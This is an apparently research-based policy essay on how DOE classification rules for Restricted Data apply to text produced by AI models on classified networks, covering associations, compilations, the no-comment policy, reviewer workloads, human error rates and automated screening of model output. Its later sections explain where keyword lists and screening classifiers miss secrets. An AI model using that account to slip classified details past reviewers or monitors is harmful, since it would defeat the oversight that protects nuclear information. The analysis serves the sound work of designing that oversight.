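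The definitions don't separate associations from compilations cleanly, because the same list can be either, depending on the guides. If a guide classified the identity of Plant A's sole suppliers, the list would reveal a classified statement and a DC could treat it as an association. If no guide mentioned suppliers, the list could only be a compilation, and the DC would have to send it to the Director. A useful test for an association is whether the DC can state the secret in one sentence and find a guide topic that covers it.

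Sinkula presents the Keystone Principle as a corollary of association. Because the link between the Harbor Project and part B is classified, an author may not put the delivery address in one memo and the tenant's name in another and call both unclassified. The Department of Energy's *2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review Final Report* uses "keystones" for the tenets that identify the specific information a guide protects. A DC who knows that the topic protects the link can recognize it even when an author has split it between documents.

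Authors may still separate classified from unclassified material. The eCFR recommends moving Restricted Data into a classified addendum when it is important to give the public as much information as possible. The addendum protects the whole secret, which the two memos would split into unprotected pieces.

### The no-comment policy

Repeating a public claim can disclose something if the audience believes that the speaker knows whether it is true. For example, if a newspaper has reported that the Harbor Project uses part B and an engineer from the project repeats the claim, listeners learn that the report was right, whereas they would learn nothing new about the project if a student repeated it.

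The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) defines a "comment" as any activity that would let someone without authorized access locate classified information in the open literature, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. The bulletin prohibits people with access to classified information from commenting, in speech or in writing.

Denying a public statement can also reveal classified information. One example in the training slides of what employees should not say is that they hope terrorists read an article because the design in it "was a joke". An employee who responds to a classified fact with "I thought everyone knew that" has confirmed it.

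Selective refusals also reveal information, as when an official in the slides answers "no" about nuclear weapons in two countries, then "no comment" about a third. The bulletin recommends declining to discuss the whole type of information. An employee whose job requires speaking on a classified subject may comment on a specific point only if they know it is unclassified.

The policy lets employees read unmarked articles that contain classified information, keep them, lend them to coworkers and forward them. Employees may not indicate which part is sensitive or correct. The department can make exceptions when it may have to discuss such a document openly for reasons of safety, public health or the environment.

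### When a model agrees with the newspaper

The bulletin applies to employees and was written long before laboratories had language models, so it does not settle whether a model can "comment". But a reply from a model trained on weapons data could have the effects the bulletin is meant to prevent. The table compares some of the Department of Energy's examples with similar model behavior. The last column is an analogy, not official guidance.

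| What an employee does with a public article | Is it a comment? | Comparable act by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a link marked "FYI" | No | Includes the article in a list of search results |
| Emails the link with the note "Check out paragraph 3" | Yes | Quotes only paragraph 3 in its answer |
| Collects only articles that contain classified information | Yes | Selects articles because they match classified reports |
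| Summarizes the article | Possibly; someone should review the summary | Summarizes the article |
| Remarks that a published figure is much too low | Yes | Replaces the figure with a higher one |

Summaries are the most troublesome of these because summarizing is among the most common uses of a language model. If an employee gives the model ten newspaper articles about the Harbor Project and asks for the main points, every sentence in the summary may come from the articles. But the articles disagree about which parts the project uses, and the model has to pick a version. If its training on classified reports affected the choice, the summary favors the true version, even though a DC who checked each sentence against the articles would find a public source for all of them.

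These concerns apply even on a classified network, where every user has a clearance, because the slides define an authorized person as someone with both a clearance and a need to know. If a model confirms the newspaper's claim to a cleared chemist with no role in the Harbor Project, it has confirmed the claim to someone who is not authorized to learn what the project uses.

An engineer trying to follow the policy can also remember where a fact came from. Training does not reliably link the facts a model learns to the classification markings of their source documents. The exception for points the speaker *knows* to be unclassified is therefore hard to apply to a model's reply, unless the system retrieved the point from a document that someone had already cleared.

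### Joining facts

Models also routinely combine facts. Someone who asks for an overview of Building 12 wants the deliveries and the tenant in the same paragraph, and a model that left one out would seem less useful. Experiments by Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a model can sometimes make such a connection even when it appears in no training document.

If the whole association appears in one answer, a DC with the right expertise can catch it in the usual way, but the DC reviewing it may not have that expertise. DOE's 2022 review explains that the department cannot consolidate its guides across all subjects because of need-to-know restrictions. Its guidance on deliveries and its guidance on the Harbor Project might therefore be in different guides, used by different DCs. The guides link topics on the same or similar information, but those links would not necessarily lead a DC from a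 delivery address to a project's parts list.

Some reviewers have wider knowledge. A "broad-based" DC at headquarters must pass more than 30 practical tests covering nearly 50 guides, but that is still well under half of the Department of Energy's guides. An engineer's report usually stays within one field, whereas a model trained on reports from several programs could combine information from them in a single sentence.

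A compilation can also build up over many answers. Suppose an employee in Plant A's purchasing office asks the model about one supplier a day, for ordinary business reasons, and after a year has asked about all 200. A DC who reviewed any single answer would see a firm's name and what it makes, both public, and would be right to pass it.

If the employee copies the answers into a spreadsheet, the existing rules work. The spreadsheet is a new document in a classified subject area, so it needs its own review, and the DC can see that the list is complete. But the Department of Energy's order describes compilation as occurring "at the document level", and if the answers stay in 200 separate conversations, there is no document with all the names for a DC to review.

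The Keystone Principle helps somewhat here, because Sinkula's wording does not mention the author's intent. A model that gave the delivery address on Monday and the tenant's name on Tuesday would have divided the secret about the Harbor Project just as the two memos did. The principle is harder to apply to the list of suppliers, because there is no classified information to divide until a guide or the Director classifies the list.

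### Does it matter that models make mistakes?

The main objection to treating a model's agreement as confirmation is that models are often wrong. An engineer from the Harbor Project speaks with authority, but a model may agree with a newspaper's claim because it is true, because many other articles repeat it, or because the user's question seemed worded to get a yes. A careful reader would therefore learn little from the model's agreement. DOE itself considers declassifying leaked information only if the disclosure is credible enough.

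The objection holds for a model trained only on public text. Readers learn nothing about the contents of classified files when such a model agrees with a newspaper, however accurate the model is.

A reader can still learn something from an unreliable model trained on weapons data, though less than from a reliable one. In an invented example, a model is given 100 newspaper claims, half of them true, and agrees with 45 of the true claims and 15 of the false ones. Someone who knew this record and saw the model agree with a claim could raise their estimate that the claim was true from 50 to 75 percent. The model's agreement would be worthless as evidence only if it agreed with false claims as often as with true ones, and a laboratory would have no reason to use such a model.

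In practice, a laboratory cannot easily object that a model's answers are too poor to confirm anything if it pays for the model because those answers are good enough to help weapons engineers.

The rule for people does not depend on their accuracy either. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, someone with access must not comment on information that is RD or merely suspected to be RD, and there is no exemption for an engineer with a poor memory. The rule about credible disclosures would not help the laboratory, since leaked information remains classified if nobody believes the leak.

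A model's errors matter less when a reader can check the facts it combines. With the Harbor Project, a reader who doubts the model can look up the delivery address and the tenant, and knows from the answer that those are the two facts to check. Errors do more damage to a compilation that is valuable because it is complete, since a reader cannot tell which suppliers the model left out or made up. Even so, a list with 190 correct names out of 200 would save an adversary most of the work. The possibility of error is a good reason for a DC to give a model's bare "yes" less weight than an engineer's, but it does not justify ignoring associations and compilations in generated text.

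### Sentence, answer, conversation or history

Reviewers therefore need to decide how much text to look at together. The smallest unit is the sentence, which DCs have practice with because the headquarters tests ask candidates to classify sentences and paragraphs and to answer multiple-choice questions. Reviewing one sentence at a time could catch a secret figure stated outright, but it would miss the link between the Harbor Project and part B whenever they appeared in separate sentences.

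Reviewing the whole answer solves that problem but leaves out the user's prompt. If the user pastes in a newspaper claim and the model replies "Yes, that's correct", the DC can't tell what the reply confirms without reading the prompt. The prompt can also supply half of an association. If it mentions that the Harbor Project is the only tenant of Building 12, an answer about deliveries to the building completes the classified association. For the same reason, the Department of Energy's slides suggest turning off replies when an employee posts a link on social media.

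A reviewer checking for confirmation or association therefore needs at least the whole conversation, including the prompts, the answers and any documents the system retrieved. Reviewing whole conversations fits the existing rules fairly well, because a saved conversation is recorded information and so counts as a document. If the laboratory treated it as a working paper, each new message would restart the 180-day period, which under the eCFR runs from the last change. A DC's decision that a conversation is unclassified would hold only until someone added to it.

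An employee who takes one answer out of the conversation creates a new document, which the DC should review separately. The DC would still need the conversation to understand what the answer confirms, much as a DC needs an analyst to explain an unlabeled plot.

Only the user's history would reveal the list of suppliers. Reviewing every history in full would be a much larger step, since DOE relies on clearances and need to know to limit what people can accumulate. It does not ask a DC to review everything a physicist has read in a year and decide whether the physicist's memory is now a compilation. A history also covers whatever subjects the user asked about, so few DCs would be qualified to review all of it.

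The department's rules for nuclear material suggest a narrower approach. The Department of Energy order *Safeguards and Security Program*, approved in August 2026, requires sites to consider "roll-up", the possibility that a thief could gather small quantities of material into an amount that needs stronger protection, but they don't have to analyze every imaginable combination. A site's own threat results and analysis show whether roll-up is credible, and a federal security official approves the scenarios that need study.

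A laboratory could treat histories the same way. The Office of Classification would first identify the compilations that matter, such as a full list of Plant A's suppliers, and issue guide topics for them. The laboratory would then check users' histories only for those compilations, and a DC could classify any it found without waiting for the Director. This would miss any compilation the Office had not thought of. It would also miss a list split between two employees who had each asked about half the suppliers, unless the laboratory combined their histories.

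## How much text do models on classified networks produce, and who reads it now?

Neither the weapons laboratories nor the Defense Department appears to have published how much text models write on their classified networks. Usually only the person who asked the model a question reads its answer. A derivative classifier (DC) sees the answer if that person prints it, copies it into a finished document or wants to send it to a less protected network. The public record shows which models are in use and how they get classified information, and the military has released some figures for its unclassified chatbots that help in estimating the volume on classified networks.

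### Models at the weapons laboratories

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that about 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories would get access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. One of the models was to run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. By August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had moved Venado to a classified network and was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Researchers at Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and its planned uses include studying how plutonium ages. (o3 is now an old model, and the laboratory may well have replaced it.)

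OpenAI's o3 model at Los Alamos has access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). That does not mean anyone trained it on the data. OpenAI had already trained o3 when a representative brought the weights to the lab in locked metal briefcases (Vox, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). The model can work with weapons data that a user types into a prompt or attaches as a file.

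*Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes a second system at Los Alamos, a chatbot called Terrier that searches more than two million documents on the classified network, some dating from the Manhattan Project. Terrier retrieves results from relevant documents instead of composing a general answer.

Terrier uses generated text internally. Language models summarize the documents, pick out keywords and extract other details, which the team can add to the map of weapons concepts that guides the search. Weapons experts can review this material but are unlikely to read all of it. The team calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalog the collection by hand. If each summary had 150 words, reading two million would take one person about 18 years, at 200 words a minute and six hours a day.

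### Models at the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, has far more users, but its main chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, is unclassified. The platform offers ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for work with controlled unclassified information, which needs safeguards but is not classified (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). The department calls this tier Impact Level 5. Level 6 is for secret data, and Breaking Defense (2026) calls "Level 7" a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

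In May 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) had agreed to deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. It is less clear how many of their models were running on classified networks then. Breaking Defense reported that all eight companies' systems had approval. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that the department had not answered questions about which companies already had full authorization. DefenseScoop's more cautious account seems better, because the announcement is written in the future tense.

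The department excluded Anthropic from the eight after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. According to DefenseScoop, those models had been the first major chatbots used in the department's classified work, through a partnership with the software company Palantir.

*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil itself already hosts models at levels 6 and 7, probably through confusion with the May agreements. The article also quotes Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, saying the department was still "looking at" moving GenAI.mil to higher classification levels.

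### Training on classified data

All these systems can be useful on a classified network without having been trained on classified documents. In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing having AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the article's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, this training could make surveillance reports or battlefield assessments part of the models.

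The Decoder reports that under the plan, the Pentagon would set up secure environments for the training and keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need clearances to see any of it. The Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified data. The announcement of the May agreements covers deploying models but does not mention training them, so it doesn't show that the plan has gone ahead.

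None of these accounts describes a model trained on Restricted Data (RD), so the model trained on Plant A's reports is still hypothetical. If the Pentagon's training data included RD, the Department of Energy's (DOE) rules would apply to it.

Training a model on a report matters to reviewers because access controls work on files. When Terrier retrieves a report, the system can first check whether the user may see it. If the laboratory later restricts the report, Terrier can stop retrieving it. But a model trained on the report has no separate file to restrict, and removing what it learned may require training a new model.

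### Instructions on marking the output

The official documents on generative AI give a reviewer little help in classifying a particular answer. The ISOO (2026) notice on AI and classified information defines a generative AI system as one that produces "new, original content", while the policy the Department of Energy approved in December 2025 calls output "derived synthetic content". If an answer is derived from other material, a DC might look for the source and copy the source's classification, but an original answer may have no source. The agencies probably didn't have this question in mind when they wrote the definitions, and a DC shouldn't base a decision on either.

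In February 2024, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, head of the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, told DefenseScoop that he could not claim "mission complete" without a classification guide for language models. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) describes it as guidance for the military's use of such models. Agencies often keep their classification guides from the public, so outsiders may not be able to tell what became of this one.

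An older rule for National Security Information fits model output surprisingly well. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) section on classification markings in the electronic environment covers pages that a database assembles in response to a query. If the system cannot work out a page's actual classification, the default is to mark the page with the highest classification level of any information in the database. The page also needs a warning, like the one on compilations, that nobody may use it as a source for classifying other documents.

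The same warning would be useful on a model's answers. The rule does not cover RD, but DOE's requirements have much the same effect, because an answer stays at system high until a DC reviews it.

The Defense Department has less need for a separate reader than the weapons laboratories do. People who restate or summarize National Security Information generally mark the result themselves, without a written appointment as a derivative classifier. An officer who asks a model to summarize an intelligence report may therefore be the only person who reads the summary and also the one who classifies it.

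Under the 180-day limit on working papers, a DC would eventually have to review every conversation that a laboratory saved. The laboratory could delete conversations before the limit, but investigators would have no record of them if they later suspected a leak. Alternatively, a DC could mark the whole log Secret Restricted Data, as with a simulation's raw data dump, but nobody would know which conversations contained the secrets.

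### Need-to-know among cleared users

System-high protection keeps answers from people without clearances, but it does much less to enforce need-to-know among cleared users. For example, an answer about how a bracket vibrates and an answer about how a weapon prevents unauthorized use may both be marked "Secret Restricted Data," although most engineers who study brackets have no reason to see the second.

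DOE has a formal system for some of the most sensitive weapon data. It assigns the data to numbered Sigma categories, and a clearance alone is not enough to see them. DOE's 2011 order on nuclear weapon data has four:

- Sigma 14 covers vulnerabilities that could let someone detonate a weapon without authority or prevent its authorized use.
- Sigma 15 covers the design and function of the systems that control a weapon's use.
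- Sigma 18 covers information that would help someone build a weapon based on a proven American design, much like the Sigma 16 category that DOE planned in 2001.
- Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices.

A retrieval system can enforce these categories if the documents are marked correctly. Bartman reports that the Terrier team had difficulty making sure users had the appropriate clearance and need-to-know. The team solved this problem, but Bartman does not explain how. Old documents are likely to be the hardest to handle because many predate the current categories.

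Generated summaries can also weaken these controls. Suppose a report contains Sigma 15 data and a model summarizes it in three sentences for the search index. If the summary includes some of that data but has no Sigma marking, a user without the authorization might see it even though the system would block them from opening the report. The laboratory can prevent this by giving each summary the same restrictions as its source. Many summaries would then be restricted more than necessary, but nobody would have to read them.

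Need-to-know is much harder to enforce in a model trained on the data. A laboratory could train a separate model for each combination of authorizations, but four Sigma categories allow 16 combinations, including no authorization. Ordinary need-to-know also depends on projects, and 20 projects would allow more than a million combinations.

A more practical arrangement would be to train one model on data that all its users may see and let it retrieve other data only when the user has permission to see it. The model might still work out restricted facts from permitted ones, as the experiments on connecting scattered facts suggest. But the laboratory would at least know which documents the model was trained on, and every user would have permission to read them.

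Automatically putting the same markings on every answer doesn't solve the problem either. If every answer carried every Sigma category, hardly anyone would be allowed to read them. Without any Sigma markings, an engineer with Sigma 15 access could forward an answer containing Sigma 15 information to a colleague without that access, and neither would see a warning. A person or a program has to decide which restrictions apply to each answer.

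### How many readers would it take?

If 10,000 people at the laboratories each got 20 answers a day from a model, and an answer averaged 400 words, they would receive 80 million words a day. A DC who reads 200 words a minute for six hours gets through 72,000 words, so reading every answer would take about 1,100 DCs. These round numbers are invented, although 10,000 users is plausible given the 15,000 scientists in OpenAI's announcement.

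Eighty million words is about 480 megabytes, at six characters a word including spaces. In two days, the model would produce as much text as all the data in the Wen Ho Lee case.

This review would require one full-time DC for every nine users. DOE does not appear to publish how many DCs it has, so it is hard to know what share of them this would occupy. Most DCs have other work, and none can review every subject. The calculation also allows no time for consulting a guide or talking to the user.

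The estimate of 20 answers a day may be too high. The War Department reported that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in its first five months and had written "tens of millions" of prompts. If that means between 20 and 90 million, the average user wrote about 15 to 70 prompts, or fewer than one each working day. If 10,000 laboratory employees used a model at that rate, between 8 and 36 DCs could read all the answers.

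That average probably understates regular use, because it includes people who had just joined and people who tried the system once. Use has also grown quickly. Military Times gives a total of 1.7 million users in August, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure for a single week in September. Scientists at Los Alamos seem to be keen users too. Gary Grider, a computing manager there, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent" on the model.

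The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Every row has 10,000 users and answers of 400 words.

| What the DCs read | Words a day | DCs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer, at the average GenAI.mil rate | 0.6 to 2.6 million | 8 to 36 |
| Every answer, at 20 a day for each user | 80 million | 1,100 |
| The same answers with their prompts and retrieved passages | 270 million | 3,750 |
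| Only one in 100 of the same answers | 0.8 million | 11 |

The third row assumes that each answer comes with a 50-word prompt and 900 words of retrieved text, which a DC would often need to see.

The last row is closest to what the existing rules require. If one answer in 100 ends up in a finished document or leaves the network, 11 DCs could read those answers, or 22 if each answer needs two readers, as files leaving Livermore's classified network do. As with simulation output, the work is manageable because most of the text stays on the network and out of finished documents.

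But a model may increase the number of finished documents. Military Times reports that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The job traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. If weapons engineers wrote reports four times as fast and produced four times as many, their DCs would have four times as much to review, even if nobody read the rest of the models' output. Engineers also have other work, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

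### Text that nobody opens

The calculation so far includes only answers that a user sees. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, also writes plans, notes and drafts for itself or for other agents. Reasoning models such as o3 also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Agents are already common on unclassified networks. The War Department counted "hundreds of thousands" on GenAI.mil in May, while Edwards gives more than 100,000 custom agents in July. The two figures may not measure the same thing.

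Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a two-page summary of 30 test reports. The agent writes 300 words of notes on each report and 2,000 words of drafts, then delivers an 800-word summary. The engineer will probably never open the 11,000 words of notes and drafts. If one in ten of the 200,000 daily answers came from an agent like this, the unopened text would add 220 million words a day, and reading it would take another 3,100 DCs.

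There is a good argument for leaving this text unread as long as the notes stay where they are and the laboratory deletes them promptly. Notes that no person opens haven't disclosed anything to anyone, and the laboratories protect most of a simulation's numbers at system high without anyone reading them.

However, agents' notes are often reused. A second agent may use them for a different employee's request, or the first may copy a phrase from them into its summary. If one of the 30 reports contains Sigma 15 data, a conclusion in the summary may depend on that data without mentioning it. The DC who reviews the summary would want to see the notes to check for this. The notes would need protection anyway, since they count as documents too.

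The laboratory could reduce the problem by giving each agent only the permissions of the person who requested the work. The agent's notes would then contain nothing from documents that person was not allowed to read, but the laboratory would have to keep the notes from everyone else. These restrictions would enforce need-to-know without requiring a DC to open every note. They would not work for the models that prepare Terrier's index, because those models have to read the whole collection before anyone asks a question.

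## How accurate are human reviewers, and could software do the first reading?

If derivative classifiers (DCs) cannot read everything an AI model writes, a program called a screening model might read it first and pass on only the answers that could contain Restricted Data (RD). A DC would still make every classification decision, since DCs may not delegate the authority to classify. The program would make mistakes, but so do people, and it has to be at least as accurate as they are.

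Public records contain much information about human error in classification, but they cover several kinds of mistakes, and the published error rates range from 0.16 percent to 83 percent.

### Inspections of DOE's own documents

The lowest error rate comes from *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. Between 2000 and 2005, teams from the Department of Energy's (DOE) Office of Classification checked 12,170 documents, or about 226,000 pages, in 34 inspections. They judged 20 documents to be misclassified and found no errors in 25 of the inspections.

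Half of the 20 errors were at the weapons laboratories, although fewer than a tenth of the documents came from there. The error rate was about 1 percent at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia combined, and about 0.09 percent everywhere else. One would expect this difference if weapons design is harder to classify than field office paperwork, though ten errors are too few to compare the laboratories with each other. A model trained on weapons data would produce text more like the laboratories' documents, so 1 percent is probably the more useful figure.

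Most of the misclassified documents were classified, but at the wrong level or in the wrong category. Failing to classify a document that should be classified is a more serious error, because nobody protects it. At Los Alamos, inspectors checked 135 new unclassified documents and found one, in the technical library, that contained classified information on nuclear weapons. At Sandia's New Mexico site, they found two in 174. The combined rate was three in 309, again about 1 percent.

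The inspections didn't measure how often DCs miss secrets, so they don't show that DCs miss 1 percent of them. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many documents containing secrets the DCs had reviewed. Missing three would be a rate of 10 percent if they had reviewed 30 such documents, but 0.1 percent if they had reviewed 3,000. Some of the three documents may never have reached a DC, in which case the author made the mistake.

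The inspections had other weaknesses. DOE has no complete inventory of its classified documents, so inspectors could not draw a strictly random sample, and GAO warns against generalizing from the results. At Los Alamos, the inspectors chose documents freely, except for two especially sensitive types that they had agreed not to request. At a service center in Albuquerque, the inspectors chose from documents that local officials had already picked out, and found no errors in the 840 they checked.

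The inspectors also worked fast. The Los Alamos team covered more than 16,000 pages, including web pages. Teams had three to ten members and stayed two to five days. Even ten people reading for five full days would have had only about 90 seconds a page, so the inspectors may well have missed some errors themselves.

Experts don't always agree on whether a document is misclassified. At the Kansas City Plant, inspectors checked 29 documents and reported two as misclassified. The plant appealed, and the Office of Classification agreed that both had been classified correctly.

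The low error rate comes from DOE's assessment of its own work, and nobody outside the department has checked these judgments about RD. GAO did not review the documents because it could not find the necessary technical expertise outside DOE. ISOO praised DOE's program in 2005 but has no authority to evaluate how DOE handles RD. I think the figures still have some value, because many of the inspectors had more than 20 years' experience and a specialist in weapon design joined the team at Los Alamos.

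Reviewers who are careful with an occasional document may be less careful when they have to read many each day. DOE had about 4,600 DCs in 2006, nearly all of whom did the job alongside their main work. The department classified about 58,000 documents in 2005, or roughly 13 per DC, not counting documents that DCs reviewed and found to be unclassified. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a full-time DC would review 180 of a model's answers every day.

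### Wrong markings and wrong decisions

The Defense Department had the highest error rate. According to Nextgov's *GAO criticizes DOD classification program* (2006), GAO reviewed 111 classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense and found marking errors in 92 (83 percent), and more than half had several errors.

That is about 500 times the rate DOE's inspectors reported, but a marking error is a different kind of mistake. An officer might correctly decide that a report is Secret but forget to write down when it should be declassified, and the report would still count as an error in the Defense Department figure. Software could fix many such omissions by refusing to accept blank fields, which requires no knowledge of secrets.

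The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) reported in its *1992 Annual Report* that its staff had found 2,878 discrepancies in 10,933 classified documents, which it described as an error rate of 26 percent. But one document can have several discrepancies, so fewer than 26 percent of the documents may have had any.

A later ISOO review came closer to measuring wrong decisions. ISOO examined more than 1,000 documents and questioned the classification of over a quarter of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program*. Some of those decisions may have been correct, but the result suggests that reviewers elsewhere in government often classify too much.

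Reviewers who search for missed secrets also flag records that should not be classified. From 1999 onward, several agencies searched publicly available records at the National Archives for information that should not have been public, and had at least 25,315 records withdrawn. The Information Security Oversight Office checked 1,353 of these records for its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) and concluded that 64 percent clearly met the standard for classification, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable.

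The share of sampled records that clearly deserved to be withdrawn ranged from only half in the worst search to 98 percent in the best. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made some of the bad withdrawals deliberately, removing unclassified records to hide which ones it cared about.

In that case, the CIA looked more closely at the first batch of records it had picked out and proposed to release 32 percent of them in full, but then withheld the whole batch, along with a similar number of unclassified records. The audit did not cover RD, and it looked at old papers rather than new documents. Still, it gives a rough human benchmark for false alarms, since trained people were clearly wrong about a quarter of the time when they flagged a record as secret.

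### Restricted Data on the open shelves

DOE ran its own search of the National Archives under a 1998 law, which Congress passed because other agencies were declassifying old files that might contain nuclear secrets. The law requires DOE to report to Congress whenever it finds RD or Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) in records released by mistake.

Reviewers examined about four million pages for the Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) and found 515 documents containing RD or FRD. The documents dated from 1950 to 1966. They came from State Department and Army files, and none came from DOE or its predecessors.

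Of the 515 documents, 307 had an improper marking for their level, their category or when they could be downgraded. DOE thought that this may have contributed to the releases. A State Department reviewer who saw no RD marking on a cable might treat it like any other old secret document. The other 208 documents were released even though they had no such marking error.

The RD and FRD also appeared on only a small share of the pages. The 515 documents had 9,191 pages, of which 1,193, or about one in eight, contained either.

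How often reviewers found anything depended heavily on which files they opened. The table compares that report with three others by the Department of Energy and one that Aftergood (2006) describes in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*.

| Source | Pages examined | Pages with RD or FRD | Rate per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | About 28 million | 60 | 2 |
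| Department of Energy (2007) | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 296 |
| Department of Energy | About 1.28 million | 574 | 448 |
| Department of Energy | 150,960 | 115 | 762 |
| Aftergood | More than 465,000 | 736 | About 1,600 |

The highest rate is more than 700 times the lowest, so reviewers could have learned very little about the next box from averages for the whole archive. Averages across a model's answers are likely to have the same problem, because a chatbot for purchasing clerks and one for weapon designers could produce RD at very different rates, even if they used the same model.

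Finding rare secrets is expensive. Aftergood quotes William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, who calculated that DOE had reviewed 204 million pages for nearly $22 million. That is only about ten cents a page, but reviewers had found just 2,766 documents with classified nuclear information, at a cost of almost $8,000 each. (The Information Security Oversight Office gave a total of just over 35 million pages a few months earlier. The larger figure may include boxes that reviewers surveyed without reading every page.)

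These reports show what people at other agencies missed and DOE's specialists found only when they rechecked the same files. Nobody seems to have checked the files a third time to find out what the specialists missed.

### Keyword lists

The simplest way to help a reviewer who isn't a nuclear specialist is to provide a list of words to look for. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, last revised in April 1996, has several hundred terms and names, including types of equipment, production processes, test sites, and companies that worked on the weapons program.

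The Department of Energy (DOE) warns in the booklet that it is "not a classification guide" and is only meant to raise awareness. DOE also writes in the 2026 edition that it "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified", but it will help a reviewer notice that a document may need to go to someone who can make that decision. The reviewer doesn't have to work out whether the information is Restricted Data (RD) or Formerly Restricted Data (FRD).

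Both booklets are written for human readers, but a programmer could turn their lists into a search program in an afternoon. The program would raise many false alarms, because some of the listed words are also common in ordinary writing. The 1996 list includes "device", "event" and "retirement", which have special meanings in weapons work, so the program would flag an invitation to a retirement event.

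A keyword search can also miss secrets written in ordinary words. "Plant A makes about eight units a week" gives away the invented plant's secret production figure, but every word in it could appear in a report on a bicycle factory. DOE says that its 1996 list is not exhaustive, but a longer list would not solve this problem, because recognizing the secret requires understanding the sentence and knowing what Plant A makes.

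The 2026 booklet therefore asks reviewers to look for nuclear terms "in context". DOE describes this as the most difficult of its three ways to spot a document that needs referral. The other two are to check whether DOE wrote it and whether it has an RD or FRD marking, but neither would help much with a model's answer, which has no DOE author and no reliable marking.

### Software that learns from examples

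Researchers have tried for about 30 years to do better than a word search. In the 1990s, DOE's Declassification Productivity Initiative looked for software to speed up the review of old records. Later, a group at the University of Texas at Austin developed a program to identify sensitive passages and tried it on emails from the Reagan administration. Neither project appears to have published how often its software missed RD.

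In a 2022 pilot, the State Department trained a model on its reviewers' decisions about diplomatic cables from the mid-1990s, then used it on cables from 1997 that were due for their 25-year declassification review. The department reported that the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers 97 to 99 percent of the time.

Agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of a program's accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose reviewers release 97 of every 100 cables. A program that released everything would agree with them 97 percent of the time and find no secrets. A program trained on people's decisions also learns their mistakes, and the test counts it as correct when it repeats them. The State Department's task was also easier than a DC's in one respect, because information that has stayed secret for 25 years is often harmless, while age alone doesn't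 make RD less sensitive.

*Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the closest thing to a screening model for nuclear information. It comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program. The screening program sorts conversations with Claude into worrying and harmless discussions of nuclear subjects, using a list of warning signs from NNSA. It should let through a student's question about reactors but not an attempt to get help with a weapon.

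In a test on artificial prompts, the program flagged 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and none of the harmless ones. It did less well once Anthropic began using it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing the news.

This is useful on a public chatbot, where hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask how to build a bomb. Los Alamos employs people to design weapons, so a program that flagged every detailed conversation about weapons would flag most of their work. A laboratory would need a program that can identify the details a guide classifies, because two answers about the same part might differ only in whether the dimension they give is classified.

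A modern language model could in principle do this by reading the guide and the answer together and naming the topic that applies. No published test appears to show how well that works with the Department of Energy's guides. The department was in a good position to find out, because it reported that all 128 of its guides were machine-readable in 2022 and that their topics had searchable keywords. But it was not using any electronic tool even to apply markings.

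DOE also has 57 practical tests that its headquarters gives DCs, and headquarters graded 2,679 completed tests over five years. For each question, the candidate has to give the right level and category and cite the guide topic. A laboratory could give a language model the same tests on a classified computer and compare its scores with people's. That would be a much better comparison than any now available, but the questions are short, so a good score would not show that the model could spot an association spread over a long conversation.

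### A million answers

Even an accurate screening model can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a laboratory's model writes a million answers, and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, contain RD. If the screening model flags 95 percent of these and 1 percent of the rest, it produces 9,500 correct flags and 9,900 false alarms.

The program flags 9,500 of the answers that contain RD and misses 500. It also flags 1 percent of the 990,000 harmless answers, which makes 9,900 false alarms. A DC who opens a flagged answer therefore has slightly less than an even chance of finding RD in it, even though the program sorts about 99 percent of all the answers correctly.

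The result depends on the base rate, which is how common RD is. The table shows results for the same program at different base rates.

| Answers containing RD | RD caught | RD missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 91 percent |
| 1 percent | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 49 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9 percent |
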